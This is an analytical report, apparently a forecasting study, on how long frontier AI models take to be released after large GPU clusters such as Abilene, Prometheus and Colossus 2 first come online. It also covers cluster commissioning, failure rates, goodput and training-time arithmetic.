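| Meta's converted data centers, 129,000 H100s | By 30 October 2024, with more than 100,000 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Under way on 30 October 2024 | 5 April 2025 | At least 157 days | Inferred |
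| The same cluster | By 30 October 2024 | Llama 4 Behemoth | Still in training on 5 April 2025 | None | None | Inferred |

Many of these lags would be far shorter if measured from the company's announcement of the cluster. Microsoft disclosed the Iowa site about ten weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, which would make the lag minus ten weeks. Meta gave the full size of its 129,000-chip cluster in September 2025, five months after releasing Llama 4. It announced its RoCE cluster before releasing Llama 3.1 405B, but measuring from that announcement would still shorten the lag by at least two months. Only xAI announced a cluster within days of switching it on, and the best-known lag of the period, 168 days, comes from that announcement. Companies that publicise a cluster early may also hurry to release models, so this lag could be shorter than is typical.

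Satellite images would have been less useful for dating clusters in these years than they are now. Epoch AI's usual method starts from the completion of a roof, but several of these clusters went into existing buildings. Microsoft says that the data center in Iowa was in place when it formed its partnership with OpenAI in 2019. Meta filled five of its own working data centers with new chips, and xAI put Colossus 1 in a former Electrolux factory. Photographs of such sites might show new trenches, generators or cooling equipment, but the age of the roof does not indicate when the chips began to work.

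## Clusters first switched on since 2025 and their models

Epoch AI has dated the largest recent sites from satellite images, so clusters that opened in 2025 mostly have more reliable start dates than older ones. Determining which model was trained at which site is now harder than dating the sites. OpenAI and Meta have each named a released model trained at one of the new sites, and SpaceX has named one that is still unreleased. Forecasters have much weaker evidence about which models were trained at the other large sites and at Google's many campuses.

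### OpenAI's Stargate Abilene

OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a company post, says that GPT-5.5 "was trained at our flagship Stargate site in Abilene, Texas". Stargate is OpenAI's long-term program for building computing capacity. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) dates the release to 23 April 2026, when paying subscribers gained access.

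Epoch AI estimates that the first building at Abilene, with 127,000 H100-equivalents, was fully operational around 26 September 2025. The second doubled the capacity to 255,000 on 24 December. By these dates, GPT-5.5 was released 209 days after the first building came online and 120 days after the second. The third and fourth buildings opened around late May, a month after the release, so GPT-5.5 can't have used more than a quarter of Abilene's current capacity. The day before the release, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were in operation at the site, which fits two buildings.

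OpenAI didn't say which phase of training took place at Abilene. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* reports that OpenAI retrained the base of the model, previously known as Spud, from scratch for the first time since GPT-4.5. That required a full pretraining run, though not necessarily at Abilene. On 11 March 2026, 43 days before GPT-5.5 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was using Abilene to train what he hoped would become the best model in the world. A model that close to release is usually in post-training, so he was probably describing reinforcement learning.

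OpenAI could still have pretrained the model at Abilene before then, since the first building had been open for 166 days when Altman spoke and xAI needed only about four months to prepare and pretrain Grok 3. OpenAI could also have used its older clusters. In that case, the 209 days resemble the lag for Grok 4, whose base model already existed when the new capacity arrived. A model that needed Abilene from the beginning might then have taken longer.

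An earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, may also have come from Abilene. According to Nvidia, OpenAI trained and served this coding model entirely on GB200 NVL72 systems, which are racks of 72 chips from the generation after the H100. Nvidia gives the release month as February 2026 and last updated its post on 6 February, so the model came out between 1 and 6 February. If OpenAI trained it at Abilene, it was released 128 to 133 days after the first building came online.

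However, Nvidia named the hardware but not the site, and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta also has GB200s. It opened 18 days after the first building at Abilene, with three times the capacity, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably uses it. The dates and chips fit both sites, so the match with Abilene is speculative.

The word "entirely" in Nvidia's description may also apply only to the later part of GPT-5.3-Codex's training. If OpenAI fully retrained no base model between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, then GPT-5.3-Codex inherited at least part of its base from before either site opened. OpenAI trained GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on a mixture of GB200s and older Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100.

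### Meta's Prometheus

Meta released Muse Wonder on 12 October 2026. The launch post, *Muse Wonder* (2026), describes the model as "trained at our gigawatt-scale Prometheus data center", which confirms this match too. In its October revision, Epoch AI puts Prometheus at 87,000 H100-equivalents on 14 October 2025 and 419,000 on 18 January 2026. The lag is 363 days from first capacity and 267 days from the January threshold.

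January is probably the better start date for this model. Epoch AI's estimate of the site's capacity stayed at 419,000 until the end of August, so Meta had at most that much for most of the period in which it could have trained Muse Wonder. The part that worked as one cluster may have been smaller. *Building Prometheus* (2026), a Meta engineering post from 9 February, describes the cluster as incomplete and as a network that would join "tens of thousands of GPUs", while Epoch AI's January figure implies about 165,000 chips. Either Meta was using the phrase loosely or many of the chips were not yet part of the cluster.

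Part of the year's wait probably had little to do with the hardware. Meta says it began a complete overhaul of its AI work 14 months before the launch, about two months before Prometheus opened. A company already running a working research program might have used the same buildings sooner.

Meta had released another model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, 176 days after the first capacity came online. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) says Meta used the first phase of the site to train "our Muse foundational models, including" Muse Wonder. This wording suggests but doesn't confirm that Muse Spark was also trained there, so the match is inferred.

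Muse Spark's status as a frontier model is also doubtful. A Meta executive said it was competitive with the leading models but not a new state of the art (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*, 2026). *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) found that it trailed two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks. Muse Wonder is the safer choice for the first frontier model from Prometheus, but choosing Muse Spark instead would cut the measured lag by more than half.

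### SpaceXAI's Colossus 2

xAI now operates as SpaceXAI, a part of SpaceX. In its share-sale filing of May 2026, quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX wrote that Grok 5 "is currently being trained at COLOSSUS II". This is as clear as OpenAI's statement about Abilene, but Grok 5 has not come out. 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese report from early December, says that the company was still testing versions of Grok 4.8.

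Epoch AI dates the first 278,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 to 19 October 2025. The site reached 556,000 on 6 April 2026 and 1.11 million on 15 June. Grok 5 had still not been released on 6 December 2026, 413 days after the first capacity came online, 244 days after the site reached 556,000 and 174 days after it reached 1.11 million.

At the end of 2025, xAI was planning to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026. On 10 November 2026, Musk suggested that it might need another two or three months, which would put its release 448 to 479 days after the cluster's first capacity came online. His estimate of Grok 3's release date was at least 48 days too early.

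Grok 5's training run may account for only part of the wait of over a year. SemiAnalysis expected in 2025 that Colossus 2 would not be fully training large models until early 2026. The plans for the model have also changed. In November 2025 Musk described a model with six trillion parameters, twice the size of the base model behind Grok 3 and Grok 4. In April 2026 he said that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with six trillion parameters and one with ten trillion, but he didn't say which would become Grok 5. In August he announced a plan to add 25 years of SpaceX data to the training. According to 新智元, the company also spent six to eight months rewriting its software for training and running models.

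SpaceXAI also shares Colossus 2. The filing describes agreements that give Anthropic access to capacity at both Colossus sites from May 2026, and 新智元 puts the number of chips involved at about 325,000. Colossus 2's growth since then is poor evidence of the size of the Grok 5 run, because Anthropic may be using some of the new chips.

Grok 4.5 may be the first released model trained on Colossus 2, though this is inferred from its training chips and its size. Reuters' *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* (2026) dates the release to 8 July and reports that SpaceXAI trained the model on tens of thousands of GB300s, a later Nvidia system than the GB200. The second phase of Colossus 2 has 110,000 GB300s. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* says the model is built on V9, a base model with 1.5 trillion parameters. Musk's April list of models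 training at Colossus 2, reported in BASENOR's *SpaceXAI Colossus 2 Is Training 7 AI Models at Once* (2026), includes two of that size. BASENOR is a weak source, and the match by size assumes that V9 was one of those two models.

Grok 4.5 was released 262 days after the cluster's first capacity came online and 93 days after the second phase did. The shorter lag would normally be the better measure, because the second phase added GB300s, the type of chip that SpaceXAI says it used. But Musk said that the models were already in training two days after Epoch AI's date for that phase. Some of the GB300s may have started earlier, or SpaceXAI may have begun the run on the first phase's GB200s.

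SpaceXAI seems to have built Grok 4.5 on a base model half the size of Grok 4's. The first model released from a cluster is not always the one the developer built the cluster for, so a forecaster waiting for the larger model has to allow for a longer lag.

### New Carlisle and Fairwater Atlanta

New Carlisle was the first of these sites to open. Epoch AI puts its capacity at 300,000 H100-equivalents on 23 June 2025, 471,000 on 23 December, 686,000 on 23 March 2026 and 818,000 on 19 October. Epoch lists Anthropic as the user but doesn't link the campus to a particular Claude model. Confirming a match would require Anthropic to state that it trained a named model there.

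The dates can't replace such a statement, because Anthropic has too many other places to train. Epoch AI's June 2026 table of sites lists about 210,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic at Amazon's campus in Madison County, Mississippi, starting on the same estimated day as New Carlisle. A second Mississippi site, Ridgeland, added about 170,000 in May 2026, and Anthropic also had capacity at Lake Mariner in New York before it gained access to the Colossus sites.

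Anthropic also releases models often. In July 2026 Kan and colleagues compared Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable, and by November Musk was comparing Grok with Claude Opus 5.5. With several new models a year and a new phase at New Carlisle every three to seven months, a forecaster could pair almost any model with almost any phase and get a plausible lag. Any match based on dates alone is speculative, so the record includes no lag for New Carlisle.

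It is not certain which developer uses Fairwater Atlanta, and Epoch AI lists OpenAI and Microsoft only as likely users. Epoch AI dates the site's first 388,000 H100-equivalents to 14 October 2025 and estimates a total of 769,000 from 14 June 2026. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex there, the lag was 110 to 115 days. OpenAI could also have done some of the work for GPT-5.5 there, since its statement about Abilene doesn't rule out a second site and it had already trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters.

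| Cluster | First capacity (H100-equivalents) | Later threshold | Model | Public release | Lag from first capacity | Lag from later threshold | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 127,000 on 26 September 2025 | 255,000 on 24 December 2025 | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 209 days | 120 days | Confirmed |
| Abilene | Same | Same | GPT-5.3-Codex | 1–6 February 2026 | 128–133 days | 39–44 days | Speculative |
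| Prometheus | 87,000 on 14 October 2025 | 419,000 on 18 January 2026 | Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | 363 days | 267 days | Confirmed |
| Prometheus | Same | Same | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 176 days | 80 days | Inferred |
| Colossus 2 | 278,000 on 19 October 2025 | 556,000 on 6 April 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 262 days | 93 days | Inferred |
| Colossus 2 | Same | Same | Grok 5 | Not by 6 December 2026 | 413 days so far | 244 days so far | Confirmed |
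| New Carlisle | 300,000 on 23 June 2025 | 471,000 on 23 December 2025 | A Claude model, uncertain which | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Speculative |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 388,000 on 14 October 2025 | 769,000 on 14 June 2026 | Uncertain | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Speculative |

### Google's many campuses

Google has more computing capacity than any single site in the table, but spreads it across many campuses. The entries for its 13 campuses in Epoch AI's June table add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of May 2026. The largest campus, at Pryor in Oklahoma, had about 310,000, or 19% of the total. New Carlisle had more than twice as many as Pryor.

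A satellite image of one new Google building is little help in predicting the next Gemini model. A training run that uses more chips than one campus holds is spread across several campuses, and a smaller run could be at any of several campuses of similar size.

Google has trained models across multiple sites for years. In its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models, the company described training the largest one in a single synchronised run on chips in several data centers. In such a run, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, and the groups combine their results before any group starts the next step. The slowest group and the slowest connection therefore limit the speed of the whole run.

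Kan and colleagues use Meta's Prometheus cluster to show how the distance between data centers affects training. Prometheus has 27 data centers on six campuses. Five of the campuses lie within 6 km of each other, and the sixth is 75 to 80 km away. A signal takes one to ten microseconds to cross the network inside one part of the cluster, but at least 500 to reach a site 100 km away. They conclude that Meta can synchronize pretraining within one region and spread reinforcement learning much more widely, because the separate parts of reinforcement learning don't need to be synchronized as closely.

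This suggests that the natural unit for Google is a group of neighbouring campuses. Its sites at Columbus, New Albany and Lancaster, all in central Ohio, together had about 517,000 H100-equivalents at the end of May 2026, almost exactly as many as Abilene. Omaha, Papillion and the eastern site at Council Bluffs, close together on either side of the Missouri River, had about 312,000. It is unknown whether Google used either group for a particular model, and the totals show only that the chips were there.

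Even a forecaster who knew which group of Google campuses trained a model would struggle to choose a start date for the lag. By Epoch AI's dates, six Google campuses gained capacity between 19 April and 17 May 2026. As with GPT-4.5, the lag should start when the last capacity the run needed came online, and only Google knows that date. The record therefore includes no Gemini models, although Google is one of the largest developers, and the statistics describe companies that build very large single sites and discuss them publicly.

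### The record as a whole

Six released models now have confirmed matches to a cluster. The summary excludes Grok 4 because its lag measures the expansion of a cluster that had already produced a frontier model. The other five lags, from shortest to longest, are 168 days for Grok 3, 209 days for GPT-5.5, six to ten months for Llama 3.1 405B, at least 285 days for GPT-4 and 363 days for Muse Wonder.

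The median lag is that of Llama 3.1 405B. Its midpoint is eight months, or about 243 days, but the median could be anywhere from about seven to ten months because Meta's start date is vague. Dating Colossus 1 from its first 25,000 chips would lengthen Grok 3's lag to 190 days but wouldn't change the median. The upper end of the range is less certain than the lower end, because GPT-4's lag would be 1,029 days if OpenAI's Iowa cluster dates from Microsoft's 2020 announcement.

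These figures leave out clusters whose models are still unfinished, so they are biased toward short lags, as a record without Llama 4 Behemoth would be. If five clusters opened on the same day and their models came out after 150, 200, 250, 400 and 500 days, the true median lag would be 250 days. A calculation on day 300 would include only the three fastest releases and give a median of 200 days.

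The final lag between Colossus 2 and Grok 5 is unknown, but it has already reached 413 days, which puts it in the upper half of the cases. That is enough to include it in the median, which depends only on the order of the values. Adding it to the five confirmed cases raises the median from 243 days to at least 264. An average could not include Grok 5 yet because it would need the final lag.

The wider record, which includes the inferred matches, depends heavily on what counts as a frontier model. If Llama 4 Maverick, Muse Spark and Grok 4.5 all count, every cluster in the set has produced one. Under a stricter definition that excludes all three, Prometheus's first frontier model is Muse Wonder, while Colossus 2 and Meta's converted data centers, where Meta probably trained Llama 4, have no frontier release. The converted data centers have gone at least 767 days without one, unless Meta trained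 a later model there without saying so.

| Set of clusters | Clusters with a release | Median for those | Clusters still waiting | Median for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed matches | 5 | About 243 days | 1 | At least 264 days |
| Confirmed and inferred, strict reading of "frontier" | 6 | At least 264 days | 2 | At least 324 days |
| Confirmed and inferred, generous reading | 8 | At least 226 days | 0 | At least 226 days |

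Several of the medians are minimums because the lags for GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 4 are minimums. The table leaves out New Carlisle and Fairwater Atlanta. Models trained at those sites may have been released long ago, so it would be wrong to count the clusters as having no released models yet.

A reasonable estimate for the next large site is eight to eleven months from first capacity, unless a modest early model would count. The spread matters more than the median, because the longest of the five confirmed lags is more than twice the shortest, and Epoch AI's dates for Abilene and Prometheus could each be wrong by three months.

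There are too few cases to tell whether the lag is getting longer or shorter. In order of cluster start date, the confirmed lags are at least 285, about 243, 168, 209 and 363 days. The next, for Grok 5, is 413 days so far. The lags fall until 2024 and then rise, but much of that change comes from comparing different companies. OpenAI's lag shortened between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5, perhaps because it pretrained GPT-5.5 elsewhere. SpaceXAI's lag is longer for both Grok 4.5 and Grok 5 than for Grok 3. Meta's lengthened if Muse Wonder is the right model to pair with Prometheus, and probably shortened if Muse Spark is.

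The recent rise could also come partly from companies now opening their sites in stages. A large campus may open with a small fraction of the capacity that its first major model needs, which adds months to a lag counted from the first building. Prometheus had almost five times its opening capacity in January, and the lag for Muse Wonder counted from that month is within the range for Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier.

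## From first power to a cluster that can hold a training run

A new cluster can't start a large training run on the day its building first gets power. Engineers still have to install and test the racks, join them into one network and remove faulty parts. Companies rarely publish the date when this work ends, so the best evidence comes from how often training jobs stop and how quickly those stops become less frequent.

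### Installing, connecting and testing

Even moving the newest racks into place is slow. In Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*, a speaker compares the weight of a Meta rack to that of an African elephant, and Meta had to design a new tug to move them. The racks also need liquid cooling, which older buildings may not supply. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster of 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs in five air-cooled buildings, where each group of 72 GPUs fills two computing racks and needs four more for cooling.

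Engineers then connect the GPUs in layers. Short, very fast links join the 72 GPUs in a group, a larger network joins the groups in a building, and another joins the buildings. GPUs in different buildings wait about 30 times as long for each other's signals as GPUs in the same rack, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Meta engineers. The links between buildings also carry less data. At Prometheus, Meta typically gives them less than a quarter of the capacity that the network inside each building could fill. Engineers therefore have to arrange the training software so that the GPUs that exchange the most data are close together.

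Power settings also need tuning after installation. Meta has to decide how many GPUs to buy 6 to 12 months before a new generation is generally available, using the supplier's limited data. Once the GPUs are running, engineers measure how much power they use on realistic workloads and adjust the limits. For the GB200 cluster, Ardestani and colleagues calculated that the site would get the most computing done if each GPU ran at 80% of its maximum power, because the power saved could run more GPUs.

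Some faults are hard to find because the machine keeps running. A network link can slow down without failing, and *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, cites an average of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by congestion. A GPU can also produce wrong numbers without reporting an error. On a run with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and finding each cause took several hours to several days. Meta now tests suspect servers by repeating a short training job and checking that the results are identical.

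Fixes also take time to reach every machine. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release pipelines* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes an update to firmware, the low-level software inside hardware, that ran for six days before an automatic safety check stopped it. It finished nine days later. The machines that failed the check had already been stuck for hours, so the update was not at fault. A cluster that needs several such updates in a row could spend more than a month on them.

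### Why one fault stops a whole run

A synchronized run moves only as fast as its slowest part, so a single failed GPU stops all the others. On Meta's largest cluster, each step normally takes about 20 seconds.

Developers limit the loss by saving checkpoints, copies of the model's state from which a run can restart. Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani (2026), in *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs*, give the values Meta uses for planning: a checkpoint every 250 seconds, 60 seconds to detect a fault and six minutes to restart. A failure occurs, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, so the expected loss is 125 + 60 + 360 = 545 seconds, or about nine minutes. More frequent checkpoints would save at most about two minutes.

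The restart is slower on larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues found that reconnecting took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Finding replacement machines could add up to five minutes, unless Meta kept some in reserve. In total, recovery at 100,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes, and Meta's data implied a failure every 18 minutes. A ten-minute recovery would leave eight minutes of useful training in every 18, or 44%.

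Meta's solution was to train several copies of the model at once, each on thousands of GPUs and a different share of the data. When a GPU fails, only its copy stops, and once repaired, that copy rejoins the others from a recent checkpoint. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay from ten minutes to three, which would raise useful time to 80%. Meta checked the effect on model quality with only 256 GPUs, so there is only indirect evidence that the method doesn't harm quality at full scale.

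Spare GPUs shorten the wait for a replacement. At Prometheus, Meta uses 64 of the 72 GPUs in each group for training and keeps the other eight idle as spares. Quirk and colleagues assume that a tray of two GPUs fails once in 20,000 hours and takes 24 hours to repair. A group has 36 trays, so one fails about every 23 days, and four spare trays will nearly always be enough. In their calculation, this arrangement produced about 2% more useful work than keeping spares only in separate racks, partly because the working GPUs can use the power that the spares don't.

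### Meta's account of Prometheus

Meta has published the most detailed record of a new cluster becoming reliable. In an October 2026 post, its engineers reported that the Prometheus cluster initially had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), a Russian report based on The Register's coverage. The count includes almost any event that sends a job back to its last checkpoint, so many interruptions did not involve a broken GPU.

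A single job on 8,000 GPUs would have stopped every 86 seconds at that rate, before it could complete a six-minute restart. A job on one group of 72 would have run for more than two and a half hours between stops. Prometheus could therefore support small experiments at first but not a large training run.

Over the next year, Meta cut the rate by 99%, to about 11 a day. Lee and colleagues also report a lower rate for the runs that produced Muse Wonder, about one interruption every 47,000 GPU-hours, or about four a day per 8,000 GPUs. They don't explain the difference, but the higher rate may come from an earlier date or cover more kinds of jobs. Later firmware fixes and other changes raised the interval to more than 54,000 GPU-hours, and Meta is aiming for 100,000.

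Goodput, the share of a run's time spent on progress that is kept, was above 85% in Muse Wonder's pretraining and above 90% in its reinforcement learning. It may be higher in reinforcement learning because the parts don't need to be synchronized as closely, so a fault stops less of the work. Both figures seem to exclude the idle spares. If they do, 85% goodput on 64 of every 72 GPUs means that about 76% of the total time of the GPUs Meta installed went to progress that was kept.

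The goodput figure also allows a rough estimate of the run's size. If every interruption lost nine minutes of training, 85% goodput would mean about one interruption per hour. At 47,000 GPU-hours per interruption, the run would have used about 47,000 GPUs. It could have been larger if Meta let the unaffected copies continue, but the estimate is consistent with Meta's earlier description of a network joining "tens of thousands of GPUs".

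### Stops in a run of 100,000 GPUs

Published failure rates can be compared by converting each to the same size of run:

hours between stops = GPU-hours per interruption ÷ number of GPUs in the run

This assumes that all 100,000 GPUs work on one run, that any interruption stops all of them, and that failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs.

| Cluster or run | Interruptions a day per 8,000 GPUs | GPU-hours per interruption | Time between stops at 100,000 GPUs |
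|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, first stage | 1,000 | 192 | 7 seconds |
| Prometheus, a year later | 11 | 17,500 | 10 minutes |
| Prometheus, Muse Wonder runs | 4.1 | 47,000 | 28 minutes |
| Prometheus, after further fixes | 3.6 | 54,000 | 32 minutes |
| Prometheus, target | About 2 | 100,000 | 1 hour |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 16,384 H100s | 3.8 | 50,700 | 30 minutes |
| Meta's run on about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 | 83,500 | 50 minutes |
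| Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs | 6.4 | 30,000 | 18 minutes |

The Llama row comes from Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures*, which reports 419 unexpected failures in 54 days. The row for 32,000 GPUs assumes eight GPUs per server, because Salpekar and colleagues give the rate as 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day.

Failures can rise faster than cluster size. At the failure rate of Meta's run on 32,000 GPUs, a run on 100,000 would stop every 50 minutes, but Meta estimates every 18 minutes for that size. Larger clusters have more network equipment per GPU and more ways for one part to disturb another, although Meta may also have counted failures differently between the two figures. An extrapolation from a small, mature cluster to a new site several times its size will probably be too optimistic.

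By the time Meta trained Muse Wonder, Prometheus was about as reliable per GPU as the cluster that had trained Llama 3.1 405B two years earlier. Its GPUs are much faster, however, so a run with the same computing power needs fewer of them and stops less often. Each is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so 40,000 of them would match 100,000 H100s. A run on the newer GPUs would stop every 70 minutes, compared with every 30 on the H100s.

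### New chip generations

The early months at Prometheus suggest that the first large site with a new generation of hardware takes longer to make usable. Nvidia's GB200 systems directly link 72 GPUs, up from eight in H100 systems, which requires longer connections and far more of them. ServerNews reports that Prometheus has over 600,000 of these connections, and that a small loss of signal quality made them reconnect repeatedly. Meta had to add continuous monitoring and stress tests to find weak links before it used the systems.

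*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that similar link errors were the most common fault on a much smaller cluster of 504 GPUs. The types of failure change as engineers fix the worst ones. Faulty GPU computation used to be the leading cause of interruptions in Meta's large runs, but Salpekar and colleagues later ranked it fourth, behind memory, other attached devices and communication timeouts.

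Later sites should benefit from much of this work. Meta applied its firmware fixes across its whole fleet, so a site that opens now can start with them, though it will still have its own loose cables and defective GPUs. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), which describes a small language model, reports high failure rates early on with a new cluster of only a few thousand GPUs. The developers cut the daily rate from 2% to 0.1% by fixing recurring faults and excluding machines that had failed before.

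No company has published commissioning times for its first and second sites with the same chips, so how much longer the first takes is unknown. Prometheus was also far larger than Meta's earlier clusters and spread over more buildings, so it is hard to attribute its delays to the new chips alone. Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, is due soon at Prometheus and may cause less trouble because it keeps groups of 72 GPUs, so engineers won't have to repeat the jump from eight.

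### How long the stage takes

A developer can start a training run before the cluster is reliable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI company Reflection, describes a run of 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs with an average goodput of 77.0%. Infrastructure fixes raised goodput from 73.2% to 92.3%. At 92.3% throughout, the run would have taken about 18 days. The lower goodput added less than four days, so waiting longer than that for a better cluster would have delayed the model.

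The reliability a cluster needs depends on the size of the run. If each stop loses nine minutes, 80% goodput requires about 45 minutes between stops. Prometheus would have needed to cut its initial interruption rate by about 97% to reach that with 8,000 GPUs, and by 99.5% with 50,000. A site can therefore be ready to train a modest model months before it can sustain the run its owner built it for.

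The fastest documented case is Colossus 1. According to Nvidia, training began there 19 days after the first rack arrived, and the whole facility took 122 days to build. The 19 days don't include the earlier work on power and cooling. Nvidia didn't say how many GPUs took part, how long they ran continuously or whether the work contributed to Grok 3. By Epoch AI's dates, the site took 22 days to grow from 25,000 GPUs to 100,000, so the first job probably used only a fraction of the final cluster. xAI was also using H100s, which other companies had already run at scale.

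Musk said Grok 3's preparation and pretraining took about four months, so getting the full cluster ready took roughly four months at most. If pretraining took three of those months, xAI had Colossus 1 ready within about a month of opening it.

The newer sites took longer, or may have. At Abilene, roughly three to four months passed between the first rack deliveries and the opening of the first building. SemiAnalysis did not expect Colossus 2 to be fully training large models until early 2026, at least ten weeks after its first capacity came online. Meta released Muse Spark less than six months after the first capacity came online at Prometheus. If Meta pretrained the model there, the site must have been able to support a run of that size within about three months, although Muse Wonder may have needed a larger and more reliable cluster.

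Judging from these cases, this stage seems to take three weeks to two months from first power with a familiar generation of chips, and two to four months at the first large sites with a new generation. It will look shorter when measured from Epoch AI's start dates, because Epoch's 150-day allowance already covers part of this work.

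## How long training takes on a cluster of a given size

Even a cluster that can sustain a large run needs time to finish one. A short formula gives the minimum:

training time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization)

If training compute is in FLOP and speed is in FLOP per second, the result is in seconds. Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of every step waiting for data from memory or results from other chips. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its H100s achieved about 40% of their peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second each.

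That peak applies to 16-bit numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and the H100-equivalent is defined by that 8-bit speed, so a developer who trains in 8-bit can finish sooner. The cases below assume the 16-bit speed and 40% utilization.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Speed achieved (FLOP per second) | Training compute (FLOP) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 10^26 | About 10 days |
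| 1.1 million | 4.4 × 10^20 | 1.5 × 10^27 | About 39 days |
| 300,000 | 1.2 × 10^20 | About 9 × 10^26 | 90 days |

In the top row, 300,000 chips × 10^15 × 0.4 gives 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP per second, so 10^26 FLOP takes about 833,000 seconds. The smaller cluster is the size of New Carlisle's first phase, and the larger is about the size of Colossus 2 in June 2026.

Training time is moderately sensitive to utilization. The ten-day run would take 13 days at 30% utilization and just under eight at 50%. Epoch AI found that utilization rose only about 1.1-fold a year among 22 models for which it was known, so this trend is unlikely to make an assumption of 40% far wrong for next year's runs. If the 40% applies only to hours of useful progress, and these make up 85% of the run (a goodput of 85%), the ten-day run takes a little over 11 days.

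Lee estimated in December 2025 that Fairwater Atlanta could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so 23 runs would take 4.8 × 10^26. For the site's 388,000 H100-equivalents, the formula gives 4.0 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days, or about 19 runs. Both calculations use 16-bit speeds, and they would match if the formula assumed 48% utilization. The gap is smaller than the possible error in Epoch AI's estimate of the site's capacity. Both calculations start from that estimate, so their agreement supports the arithmetic but not the number of chips.

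### Bigger clusters, similar run lengths

By this arithmetic, Fairwater Atlanta could repeat GPT-4's original training run in less than two days. A forecaster might therefore expect each new cluster to shorten the wait for the next model. In practice, developers have used faster clusters to train larger models and have kept the length of the run about the same. Epoch AI lists these durations, some of them estimates:

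| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 15 days |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 64 days |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 days |
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia) | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 92 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 days |
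| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 days |

Training compute rose about 17-fold from GPT-4 to Grok 3, but all five runs lasted between 89 and 100 days. Most of the longest runs on Epoch AI's list are not among the largest. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon-180B for 180 days with less than a fifth of GPT-4's compute, and LG trained EXAONE 4.0 for 133 days with even less. A developer with fewer chips may have to train longer to get a competitive model.

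These durations also suggest that the trend toward longer runs may have slowed after GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, a period that includes the increase from two weeks to three months. If runs had kept lengthening at that rate after GPT-4, Grok 3 would have taken about 180 days, twice as long as it did. Two or three long runs since Grok 3 could have restored the trend, but developers have published few durations for their largest recent models.

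Smaller developers have published more. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a run that Marin, a ten-person open-source project, started in August 2026. The model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active per token, and Marin planned to pretrain it on 18 trillion tokens over about three months. At six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. About 800 H100-equivalents could do this in 90 days at 40% utilization, though sparse models like this one often run less efficiently and need more.

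The planned run would therefore last about as long as xAI's run for Grok 3, with less than a hundredth of the compute. Another recent run, Reflection's Beam, took about three weeks, so three months is a common choice for an ambitious run rather than a technical requirement.

Developers mostly decide how long training will take before it starts, when they choose the model's size and the amount of data. Marin's team first trained a series of smaller models and used them to predict how well the large one would do. For an earlier model with 129 billion parameters, the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, came within 1% of the prediction. With forecasts this accurate, a developer can decide in advance whether another month of training is worth the delay.

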